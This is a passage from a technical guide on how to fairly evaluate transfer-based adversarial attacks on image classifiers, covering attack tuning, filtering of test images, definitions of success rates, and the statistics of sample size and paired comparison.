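The combination is far stronger than plain I-FGSM but needs no more gradients, because it uses only one altered copy per step. Replacing PI-FGSM with NI-FGSM or MI-FGSM changed average target accuracy by no more than 0.04 points. Adding more techniques did not always strengthen the attack. Including Admix raised target accuracy from 42.42% to 44.11%, possibly because the altered images no longer resembled the surrogate's training images.

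The next table gives average target accuracy (%) with a ResNet-50 surrogate at 8/255 when Li and colleagues added seven methods to each base. LGV fine-tunes the surrogate with a high learning rate and collects models during training.

| Method added | Plain I-FGSM | Strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79 | 35.70 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 |
| SGM | 72.56 | 31.97 |
| NAA | 70.34 | 38.04 |
| FIA | 68.48 | 38.22 |
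| MoreBayesian | 63.40 | 27.09 |
| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 |
| RFA | 47.49 | 43.00 |

All seven methods improve plain I-FGSM, but only LGV, SGM and MoreBayesian improve the strong combination. RFA and DRA have the best results with the plain base and the worst with the strong one. The strong base leaves less room for improvement, which would explain smaller gains but not why the other four methods weaken the attack. They may partly duplicate or interfere with techniques already in the base.

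Zhao and colleagues found rankings to be more stable, with the order within each category staying largely the same when they combined attacks with one technique from another category. Both findings may be right, because the TA-Bench combination adds five techniques rather than one.

The base also affects how generator networks compare with iterative attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested the iterative techniques one at a time and found that generators were generally the strongest attacks. Li and colleagues compared generators with the strong combination at 8/255, using a ResNet-152 surrogate. Average target accuracy was 52.91% under the best generator, GAPF, and 31.14% under the combination.

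A new method should be tested on both the plain base and the strong one. The plain one shows whether the idea works by itself, and the strong one shows whether it would help an attacker who already uses the standard techniques.

### Tuning every attack equally

Wu and colleagues' main results show how much a single setting can matter. Their attack, SGM, favours the skip connections by multiplying the gradient by a decay factor wherever it passes through a residual module. When transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception v3, SGM succeeded on 44.84% of images with a factor of 0.5 and on 57.22% with 0.2. MI-FGSM succeeded on 50.22% and DI on 53.95%, so SGM beats both with a factor of 0.2 but neither with 0.5.

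Wu and colleagues tested a range of factors and used 0.2 for ResNets in that comparison, but left the rival attacks at the settings from their original papers. SGM's lead over DI could therefore come partly from unequal tuning. In SGM's favour, the best factor depended mainly on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so an attacker could find it using only models they already had. Wu and colleagues did this for their ensemble attack, choosing the factor for each surrogate by testing it against another surrogate.

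Guo and colleagues took more care with a rival attack, SGM, trying nine decay factors and reporting its best result. They also ran ILA for 100 steps instead of the default 10 because it performed better that way. Generator attacks need the same care. Zhao and colleagues found that the transfer success of one generator, GAP, varied by about 25 points at a test limit of 16/255, depending on the perturbation limit used to train it.

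Equal tuning means that every attack, including the baseline, gets the same number of trial configurations on the same validation images. If a new method has three settings with five values each, a full search takes 125 trials. A baseline with one setting and five values needs only five, but tuning could also cover its steps, step size and copies. The validation images must be separate from the test images, as in TA-Bench. Otherwise, the method with more trials has more chances to overfit the test set.

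### Lessons from a benchmark of over one hundred attacks

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison so far. It sorts more than one hundred attacks into six categories, by whether they change the gradient, the input, the loss function or the surrogate, combine several surrogates, or train a generator. It tests them on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Untargeted attacks run for ten steps, and MI-FGSM is the default base for most categories. The success rates count every wrong label, even on images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

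Many newer methods did not beat older ones. VMI-FGSM averaged a success rate of 52.7%, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%). Among input transformations, DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, reached 68.1%, and 7 of the 15 later entries scored lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out relevant baselines.

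However, the benchmark doesn't equalise computation either. VMI-FGSM computes many gradients per step and AI-FGTM only one, so AI-FGTM's lower success rate doesn't show that it uses each gradient less effectively. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because it also computes one gradient per step, and AI-FGTM scored slightly below its 38.3%. OPS has the highest success rate of the input transformations, 91.2%, but it accumulates gradients over many transformed images, and the success rates alone don't show how much of its lead comes from its design rather than the extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack uses.

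In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues seem to draw too strong a conclusion when they write that weighting all the surrogates equally is suboptimal and that four methods that adjust the weights or gradients do better. The table compares these methods on the four transformers, none of which was a surrogate.

| Ensemble attack | Average success on four transformers (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 54.4 |
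| AdaEA | 54.1 |
| SVRE | 54.2 |
| SMER | 55.3 |
| CWA | 39.7 |

Only SMER is ahead, by less than a point. This agrees better with TransferBench's earlier finding that adjusting the surrogates' weights never beat equal weighting.

### When random resizing helps and when it hurts

DI is part of many base attacks because it usually improves transfer. In June 2026, Jiang and Chen showed that it can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They added DI to ten-step MI-FGSM at 16/255, using a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one as surrogates. The table gives success rates (%) on 1,000 ImageNet images.

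| Target | Standard surrogate, no DI | Standard surrogate, DI | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust surrogate, DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

DI helped the standard surrogate and hurt the robust one on every target, so the robust surrogate's lead depends on which attacks use DI. The lead is 32 points if neither attack uses it and only 7 if both do. If each attack uses the setting that suits it better, the lead is about 17 points. This is the most useful figure for comparing the two surrogates, because giving both attacks the same settings is not always fair.

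Jiang and Chen think the difference may come from noise in the gradients, though they do not claim to have established this. DI averages over resized images, which reduces noise but also moves the gradient away from its original direction. A standard network's gradient changes a lot under tiny changes to the image, so the averaging helps more than it hurts. A robust network's gradient is already stable, so there is little noise to remove. Jiang and Chen measured this stability as the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly altered versions of it. The average was about 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one.

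Against Swin-B, adversarially training the surrogate with even very small perturbations reversed the effect of DI. DI added 13.0 points with a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate, but subtracted 5.5 points when the surrogate had been trained with perturbations of up to 0.5/255. The drop was largest, at 12.5 points, for a training limit of 2/255. Against ViT-B the change was less abrupt, and DI made almost no difference at training limits of 0.5/255 and 1/255.

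The effect extends beyond MI-FGSM. Jiang and Chen added DI to ten attacks. On Swin-B, it weakened all ten when the surrogate was robust and strengthened nine when the surrogate was standard. These results are not fully independent, because the attacks share images and much of their design. With the robust surrogate, only four of the ten drops in attack success were statistically clear on Swin-B, compared with nine on ConvNeXt-B. The changes were a few points on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100. The robust surrogates were all trained against l-infinity perturbations, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of robust model.

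These results may help explain why RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, did so badly with the strong TA-Bench combination, which includes random resizing. Li and colleagues did not test RFA without the resizing, so this is a guess.

Jiang and Chen propose using gradient stability to decide when to switch DI off. Their rule did no better than checking whether the surrogate was adversarially trained, and on CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven surrogates. It is simpler to run the attack with and without DI on the tuning targets.

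### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Run all the attacks in one library, with the same model weights and preprocessing. Set the number of steps, step size, starting point and number of copies explicitly instead of relying on defaults.
2. Before testing anything new, reproduce a published result for a simple attack such as MI-FGSM under its original settings. If the result is far off, find the cause first.
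3. Set a maximum number of gradients per image, such as 200, and let each attack divide it between steps and copies.
4. For each new method, build a matched baseline with the same augmentation and the same number of gradients, but without the new idea. Include the best older method of the same type as well.
5. Plot success against steps on the tuning targets, and choose each attack's stopping point from its own curve.
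6. Give every attack the same number of tuning trials on the same validation images. For each surrogate, include a trial with DI and one without.
7. Test each method on plain I-FGSM and on a strong combination. If it improves only the plain base, limit the claim to that base.
8. Publish the final settings with the success rates, together with the gradients per image, the running time on named hardware and any one-off training cost.

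## Selecting test images and scoring the attack

Two evaluators can use the same models, epsilon and attack settings and still report different success rates because they tested different images or counted successes differently. The success rate depends a lot on how they treat images that the target misclassifies before any attack. Some papers remove these images, while others count them as successes.

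### Validation images and the competition set

Most ImageNet evaluations take their images from either the 50,000-image validation set or a fixed set of 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. Li and colleagues sampled theirs from the validation set. Wang and colleagues used competition images, as did *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*.

The competition's organisers wanted pictures that were not in any public dataset, so that entrants could not overfit to them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers collected new images, labelled them with a pre-trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images were the development set, which entrants received at the start, and researchers may have tuned many attacks on them since. Each image comes with a target label, so different papers can aim targeted attacks at the same wrong classes.

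This way of labelling probably made the set easier than a random sample. Every label began as a classifier's prediction, so images that were hard for that classifier to label are likely to be rare. Error rates from two papers support this. The Inception v3 network used by Guo and colleagues misclassifies 22.55% of unmodified validation images, while in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, Inception v3 misclassified only 17.7% of the competition images even after an I-FGSM attack. The networks and their preprocessing may differ, but the gap is hard to explain unless the competition images are easier. A model's published validation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its clean accuracy on the competition set.

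### What each filter removes

A filter keeps only the clean-correct images, meaning those that a stated set of models classifies correctly before any attack. Papers differ in which models they include in this set. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and, in its main white-box tests, attacked each model only on images that it classified correctly. The table compares this rule with the others in use.

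| Images kept | Example | Clean errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all surrogates | Wu and colleagues | The target's |
| Correct on all targets | Guo and colleagues | The surrogate's |
| Correct on all ten main models, each used in both roles | Li and colleagues | None, until someone adds a model |
| Correct on every system compared | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | None |
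| Correct on the model under attack | Su and colleagues | None for that model, but each model has its own set of images |
| All, with no filter for individual targets | Wang and colleagues | Both the surrogate's and the target's |

Filtering on the surrogates keeps only images that they classify correctly, but the target may still misclassify some of them. The transfer score counts those errors as successful attacks. If the target misclassifies 10% of the remaining images, even an attack that changed nothing would have a 10% success rate.

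Filtering on the targets removes this problem. The surrogate's own errors may remain, but they do less harm because the attack can still raise the loss on an image the surrogate already misclassifies. However, these errors inflate the attack's white-box success rate on the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues apply no such filter, although their formal definition of an adversarial example requires the target to classify the clean image correctly.

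### How fast the pool shrinks, and which images remain

Su and colleagues began with 1,000 random validation images and kept the 327 that all 18 of their models classified correctly. The weakest model, a very small MobileNet, has an accuracy of 41.5%, so it alone would leave about 415 images. The other 17 models together removed only about 90 more.

If the models made their mistakes independently, the share of images left would be the product of their accuracies:

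0.569 × 0.715 × … × 0.827 ≈ 0.002

That would leave about two images out of 1,000. In fact 327 remain, which shows that the models largely fail on the same images and that the remaining ones are easy for nearly every classifier.

Easy images are probably harder to attack, because the true class tends to have a larger lead over the others. Suppose a target classifies 700 images correctly, and every other model also gets 400 of those right. If an attack succeeds on 40% of those 400 and on 70% of the other 300, its success rate is 53% on all 700 but only 40% on the 400. Adding a weak model to the filter can therefore lower the success rate on every other target, even though the attack and those targets haven't changed.

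The bias may affect comparisons less than it affects the percentages. Su and colleagues repeated their experiments on the 327 common images and got results consistent with their main ones.

The validation set is large enough for a strict filter, since more than 16,000 images would remain even if only a third passed. The competition set is much smaller. A single model with a clean error of 40% would leave at most 600 images, which may be too few to distinguish similar attacks. It is therefore better to leave very weak models out of the main filter, along with adversarially trained ones, which often have lower clean accuracy.

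### Three scores for the same attack

Let f be the target, xᵢ a clean image with true label yᵢ, and x′ᵢ the attacked version. There are n images, and the target classifies m of them correctly before the attack. The three usual scores are

success over all images = (number with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

success over clean-correct images = (number with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m

target accuracy = (number with f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

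The next table shows an invented example with 1,000 images and a target whose clean error is 30%.

| | Wrong after the attack | Right after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Wrong before the attack | 290 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The attack's success rate is 57% over all images (570/1,000) and 40% over clean-correct images (280/700), and target accuracy is 43% (430/1,000). An attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 30% over all images and 0% over clean-correct images, with target accuracy at 70%. If every image were clean-correct, the two success rates would be equal, and target accuracy would be 100% minus their shared value.

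Subtracting the clean error from the 57% gives 27%, which is not the success rate on any set of images. It also has to be divided by the clean accuracy. With S for success over all images and c for clean error,

success over clean-correct images ≥ (S − c) / (1 − c)

Here the right-hand side is 0.27/0.70, or 38.6%. The true figure is slightly higher, at 40%, because the attack corrected ten of the target's mistakes. The formula is exact if every image that was misclassified before the attack stays misclassified.

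The choice of score mainly changes the gaps between attacks when they are ranked on a single target. If the target's clean error is 30%, a 10-point lead measured on the images it classifies correctly without an attack becomes a lead of about 7 points measured on all images. When scores over all images are averaged across several targets, those with a high clean error therefore have less influence on the ranking.

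The choice between success rate and accuracy under attack matters more when ranking target models. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and an attack fools it on half of the images it originally classified correctly, while model B has 60% clean accuracy and the attack fools it on a fifth of them. The success rates are 50% and 20%, so B looks far more robust. But if the images each model already misclassified stay misclassified, accuracy under attack is nearly equal, at 45% for A and 48% for B. The success rate better measures the damage the attack does, while accuracy under attack measures how often the classifier would still be right in use.

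Clean errors matter much less in targeted attacks, because a mistake counts as a success only if it matches the label the attacker chose. The evaluator should report the share of images on which the target model returns that label rather than accuracy, which also falls when the attack produces some other wrong label.

Another possible denominator is the set of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. An attack might fool the surrogate on 200 of 1,000 images, and fool the target on 100 of those 200 but none of the other 800. Its success rate is then 50% if the evaluator counts only the 200 images and 10% if the evaluator counts all 1,000. An attacker could make the same selection because they can see the surrogate's predictions, but a paper that does so also needs to report how many images it dropped.

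### Is a 40% success rate mostly clean error?

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes a target called AT, which was adversarially trained with a 2020 method by Wong, Rice and Kolter. I-FGSM from ResNet-50 scores 39.7% on AT, higher than on any of the seven undefended targets. For example, it scores 36.5% on VGG-16 and 15.7% on Swin. Read literally, these figures would mean that adversarial training made the model easier to fool.

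A high clean error is a more likely explanation. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 21 score between 39.7% and 43.6% on AT, while the full set ranges from 15.7% to 88.3% on Swin. Switching from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM adds 21 points on VGG-16 but less than one on AT. We would expect this if AT misclassifies a fixed group of images under every attack.

An earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They attacked a different adversarially trained ResNet and reported its "victim error rate" instead of a success rate. With LinBP, the error was 39.92% at an epsilon of 0.05 and 37.10% at 0.03. On ordinary targets, LinBP's average success fell by 29 points over the same range. Extrapolating the robust model's two results linearly to an epsilon of zero gives an error of about 33%, and the same calculation for ILA gives 35%. These are only rough estimates of the clean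 error, but they suggest that most of the reported error was there before the attack.

Filtered images give much lower rates. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD from a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of clean-correct images, and the strongest attack, OPS, fooled it on 2.2%. But those attacks had a limit of 4/255 instead of 16/255, and the robust model may be a different one, so the difference can't be attributed to the filter alone.

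Targeted results are weaker evidence because targeted attacks often fail on ordinary models too. Most targeted attacks in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues score between 0.0% and 0.3% on AT, which fits the idea that the untargeted errors have little to do with the attack. However, OPS scores 45.2%, so strong attacks can clearly affect this model.

These results suggest that most of the 40% is clean error, but they do not determine the exact share. Some images may be so close to a decision boundary that almost any perturbation of 16/255 changes AT's prediction. AT would classify those images correctly before the attack and wrongly after nearly all attacks, which would also produce similar scores. The next table uses the formula above to show how much the interpretation depends on AT's clean error on these 1,000 images. The three clean errors are assumed, and the other figures are success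 rates (%).

| Attack | Over all images | Clean-correct, if clean error is 20% | Clean-correct, if clean error is 30% | Clean-correct, if clean error is 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 25.8 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 37.1 | 28.1 | 17.5 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 35.9 |

GRA, which averages gradients from points near the image, looks only moderately better than MI-FGSM on the published scores. If AT's clean error is 39%, though, GRA succeeds almost seven times as often as MI-FGSM. Running the 1,000 unmodified images through the same model would measure its clean error, and it takes one prediction per image.

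### Adding models later

Li and colleagues report target accuracy because it makes adding models to TA-Bench easier. A fair success rate often requires images that every target classifies correctly. If a new target misclassifies some of them, the evaluator has to drop those images and recalculate every earlier result. With accuracy, the images stay fixed and the evaluator only has to calculate results for the new model.

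The new model's accuracy under attack also counts the images it misclassified before the attack as errors. Suppose it classifies 90% of the fixed images correctly before an attack and 50% afterwards. The formula gives an attack success rate of 40/90, or about 44%, over clean-correct images, not 50%. Each added model's clean accuracy therefore has to appear beside its accuracy under attack. Any clean errors by the 15 held-out models in TA-Bench could only have lowered their accuracy, so they can't explain why the attacks looked weaker on those models.

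Li and colleagues also promised to provide the filenames of their 5,000 images, so that others can reproduce the results and test new attacks on the same images. A description such as "5,000 random images that all targets classify correctly" is not enough to recover the same set. If 16,000 images qualify, two random draws of 5,000 will have only about 1,560 in common. A second team may also find a different set of qualifying images, because different weights or preprocessing can change which images a model classifies correctly.

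Publishing each model's prediction for every clean and attacked image is even more useful, because other researchers can then apply a new filter or calculate any of the three scores without rerunning the attack.

### Choosing a filter and a score

1. Use validation images when the filter covers many models or the percentages themselves matter. Use the competition set to compare results with papers that used it, and state that its images are probably easier.
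2. To rank attacks, keep only images that all the main surrogates and targets classify correctly, and use the same images for every attack. Either success rate or accuracy will then do.
3. To compare targets, report success over each target's own clean-correct images, and also its accuracy before and after the attack on the full, unfiltered sample. If the targets' own sets differ a lot, repeat the comparison on the images they share.
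4. Give very weak or adversarially trained models a separate filter, so that they do not determine the images for all the others.
5. Before any attack, run the clean images through every model, using the same file format and preprocessing as in the attack test. Apply the filter to these predictions.
6. Treat a published success rate over unfiltered images as uninterpretable for a given target until its clean error on those images is known.
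7. Publish the filenames, true labels, exact model weights and individual predictions, along with the number of images before and after filtering.

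## How many test images are enough

Evaluators usually attack 5,000 of the ImageNet images that pass the eligibility filter. Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both used that number in 2020, as did Li and colleagues for TA-Bench in 2023. In their other 2023 paper, on intermediate-level attacks, Li and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are much smaller.

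RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks, also uses 5,000 ImageNet images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) drew them at random from the validation set to make testing faster, then fixed the sample and released the image IDs. The example ImageNet command in the package's documentation still specifies 5,000 images. RobustBench runs white-box attacks, so it is a precedent for the sample size but not for transfer testing.

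Some recent work uses fewer images. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 1,000, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, generally uses 500. All three sizes can be reasonable, depending mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect and whether both attacks use the same images.

### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose an attack would succeed on a share p of all eligible images, and the evaluator tests a random sample of n. Each image scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of one score is

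p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller. Its square root is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the measured success rate and p:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In a large sample, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For 500 images and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval extends 4.4 points either way. The table gives this half-width for other sample sizes.

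| Images | Half-width at 50% (points) | Half-width at 10% or 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Halving the half-width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. At a success rate of 50%, going from 100 images to 1,000 reduces the half-width by almost seven percentage points, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 reduces it by less than half a point.

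The formula assumes a random sample, but many papers use the same fixed set of competition images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles the same problem in language model tests by treating the questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. On that view, the interval for a fixed set of 1,000 images describes how far the score might move on another 1,000 images of the same kind, but not on images of a different kind.

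Real samples can differ by more than the table might suggest. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found differences of up to 12.5% in transfer success between random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images. That is an extreme case. At a success rate of 50%, two such samples should differ by more than 4.4 points only about one time in 20, so a 12.5-point gap would probably appear only between the highest and lowest results from a great many samples.

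### Rates near 0% or 100%

The simple interval fails when an attack succeeds on almost none or almost all of the images. If an attack succeeds on 0 of 500 images, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known success rates. With 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

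They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. (The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than necessary.) With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.76% for 0 successes in 500, and from 0.11% to 1.45% for 2 successes in 500, where the simple interval would start below zero. An evaluator can use the Wilson interval at every success rate, since it nearly matches the simple interval in the middle of the range. The Python library SciPy computes it from the number of successes and the number of images. *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on transfer attacks against deepfake detectors, gives Wilson intervals for its success rates. One attack succeeded on 6.8% of 713 images, with an interval from 5.2% to 8.9%.

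### Two attacks on different images or the same ones

Suppose attack A succeeds on 52% of images and attack B on 50%. If each attack had its own random sample of n images, the variances would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √( (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n )

With 1,000 images per attack, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. Reducing it to 1.0 point, half the difference, takes 5,000 images per attack.

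A paired comparison, which tests both attacks on the same images, needs far fewer. Some images are easier to attack than others, and this affects both attacks alike. The next table shows an invented result on 1,000 shared images.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 460 | 60 | 520 |
| A fails | 40 | 440 | 480 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The attacks have the same outcome on 900 images, which therefore can't favour either one. Only the other 100 separate them, 60 in A's favour and 40 in B's. Write b and c for these two shares of the sample, here 0.06 and 0.04. The standard error of the difference is

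SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

This is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.0 point. A thousand shared images therefore give the same precision as 5,000 separate images for each attack.

McNemar's test uses the same 100 images. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the attacks were equally strong. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly and gives 0.057. The evidence for A is therefore borderline, and the two values do not justify opposite conclusions. The exact version is safer when the attacks disagree on only a few dozen images.

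The paired bootstrap is another way to answer the same question. The evaluator draws 1,000 images from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the difference between A and B. Each drawn image keeps its outcomes for both A and B, which preserves the pairing. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for complicated scores, such as the area under a curve of success against epsilon, although Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are also too narrow in small samples.

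Separate error bars for A and B are a poor guide here. Both intervals extend 3.1 points either way and overlap heavily, even though the paired evidence is borderline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out more generally that one error bar per model can't always settle comparisons between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives formulas for both methods and notes that the paired one usually gives narrower intervals.

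All paired methods need the outcome for each image. A reader can't tell from the totals of 52% and 50% whether the attacks disagree on 2% of the images or on 98%. The difference would be about 4.5 standard errors in the first case and 0.6 in the second. One attack on 5,000 images and 90 surrogate-target pairs gives 450,000 yes-or-no results, which fit in 56 kilobytes. If these are released, a later researcher can compare a new attack with the old one image by image without rerunning the old one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language-model tests, already runs paired bootstrap and permutation tests on a table of results for individual items.

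### Calculating the sample size

A test set is too small if the expected difference between the attacks is only two standard errors. For example, if attack A's true lead were 2 points and the attacks disagreed on 10% of images, a test on 1,000 images would detect the lead only about half the time. In the other half, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors by chance.

Miller gives a sample-size formula that takes this into account. For a paired comparison of two attacks, each run once, it becomes

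n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ² ≈ 7.85 × D / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and D is the share of images on which the attacks have different outcomes, both written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises that chance to 90% and increases the required sample by about a third.

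The table gives the number of images needed for an 80% chance of detection. The last column is for attacks tested on separate images, with success rates near 50%.

| Smallest difference (points) | D = 5% | D = 10% | D = 20% | Separate images, per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 | 39,200 |
| 2 | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 430 | 860 | 1,740 | 4,360 |
| 5 | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,570 |

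D has to come from a pilot, preferably on the tuning images and tuning targets. Two versions of one attack will probably agree on most images, while a generator network and an iterative attack may disagree on many more. If no pilot is possible, 20% is a more cautious assumption for D than 10%.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and on that basis Miller advises that new language-model tests have at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9, which is about what two attacks would have if they disagreed on 11% of images. The advice therefore applies to transfer attacks only when the attacks disagree about that often and there is no need to detect differences smaller than 3 points.

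### Two published gaps

The three best base attacks in TA-Bench differed only in their momentum method, with average target accuracies of 42.42% (PI-FGSM), 42.45% (NI-FGSM) and 42.46% (MI-FGSM). On 5,000 images, the 0.03-point gap between the first two is an average of 1.5 images per surrogate-target pair.

If two of these attacks disagreed on only 1% of images for a given pair, detecting a difference of 0.03 points on that pair would still take about 870,000 images. ImageNet's whole validation set has 50,000. Averaging over 90 pairs lowers the requirement, but by an unknown amount. With differences this small, other small errors would matter more. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of two standard software libraries changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 images, about five times the 0.03-point difference. Li and colleagues rightly call the differences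 between the three methods marginal.

In TA-Bench, adding Admix to the best combination raised average target accuracy by 1.7 points, and adding SI, which rescales the pixel values, raised it by 0.7. If the two attacks in each comparison disagreed on 10% of images, the standard error for a single pair would be 0.45 points. On one pair, the gap for SI would then be borderline and the gap for Admix would be clear. Averaging over 90 pairs reduces the uncertainty in both.

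A gap of 1.7 points is much less convincing in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which uses a tenth as many images and three targets. At 4/255, MEF had an average success rate of 8.6% and BFA 6.9%. The next table converts the rates on each target into numbers of images out of 500. The last column treats the two attacks as if they had used separate images, because the published rates do not show on how many images both attacks succeeded.

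| Target | MEF | BFA | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 78 | 66 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B | 14 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Swin-B | 37 | 28 | 1.2 |

None of these differences is close to two standard errors. A paired test could be more favourable to MEF. On ConvNeXt-B, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.05 if the attacks disagreed on 30 images or fewer, which would require MEF to have succeeded on at least 57 of the 66 images where BFA succeeded. This is possible, but it can't be determined from the totals alone. If the attacks disagreed on 8% of images, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-point gap on a single target would take about 2,200 images, more than twice the size of the competition set.

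The same 500 images are enough to show that OPS was the strongest attack in that test. It led MEF, the runner-up, by 5.4 to 6.2 points on the three targets, or 2.5 to 3.8 standard errors even without pairing the results by image. But 500 images are too few to rank the targeted attacks at 4/255, where OPS had the only four successes. The paired test can be computed from these counts alone, because the four successes are the only images on which OPS and any other attack disagree. The exact McNemar p-value for OPS against each of the others is 0.125.

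### Averages over several targets

Testing 500 images on three targets does not give 1,500 independent outcomes, because several targets are likely to misclassify an image that is easy to attack.

Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 validation images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly, then added plain noise or changed the contrast, without any attack. At least one classifier changed its prediction on 9,615 of the images, about half. Adversarial examples made from these fragile images transferred to many more models than those made from the other half. The perturbation limit was high, at 38/255, so the share of fragile images would probably be lower at the usual limits.

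If T targets have equal success rates and the outcomes on any two of them have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (T − 1)r)/T )

With 1,000 images, eight targets and a correlation of 0.4 between targets, the average is as precise as a test of about 2,100 independent images, not 8,000. That equivalent number stays below 2,500 (1,000/0.4) no matter how many similar targets the evaluator adds.

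An evaluator can calculate the standard error of the average gap without estimating r. For each image, the evaluator subtracts the share of targets that attack B fools from the share that attack A fools. The standard error is the standard deviation of these n differences divided by √n. A bootstrap must likewise keep each image's results for all the targets together. Results from repeated runs on an image must also be grouped, because the runs do not increase the number of images. *ARMOR++* takes the majority outcome over three random seeds and counts each image once.

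This standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of images, with the targets held fixed. The average over eight targets may be very precise for those eight and still be a poor predictor of the result on a ninth.

### Many comparisons

A benchmark with many attacks will produce some apparent differences by chance. The 27 gradient-based attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark form 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally strong, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 18 false differences on average.

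The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, made 21 comparisons and so required a p-value below 0.05/21, or 0.0024. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. For m comparisons, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

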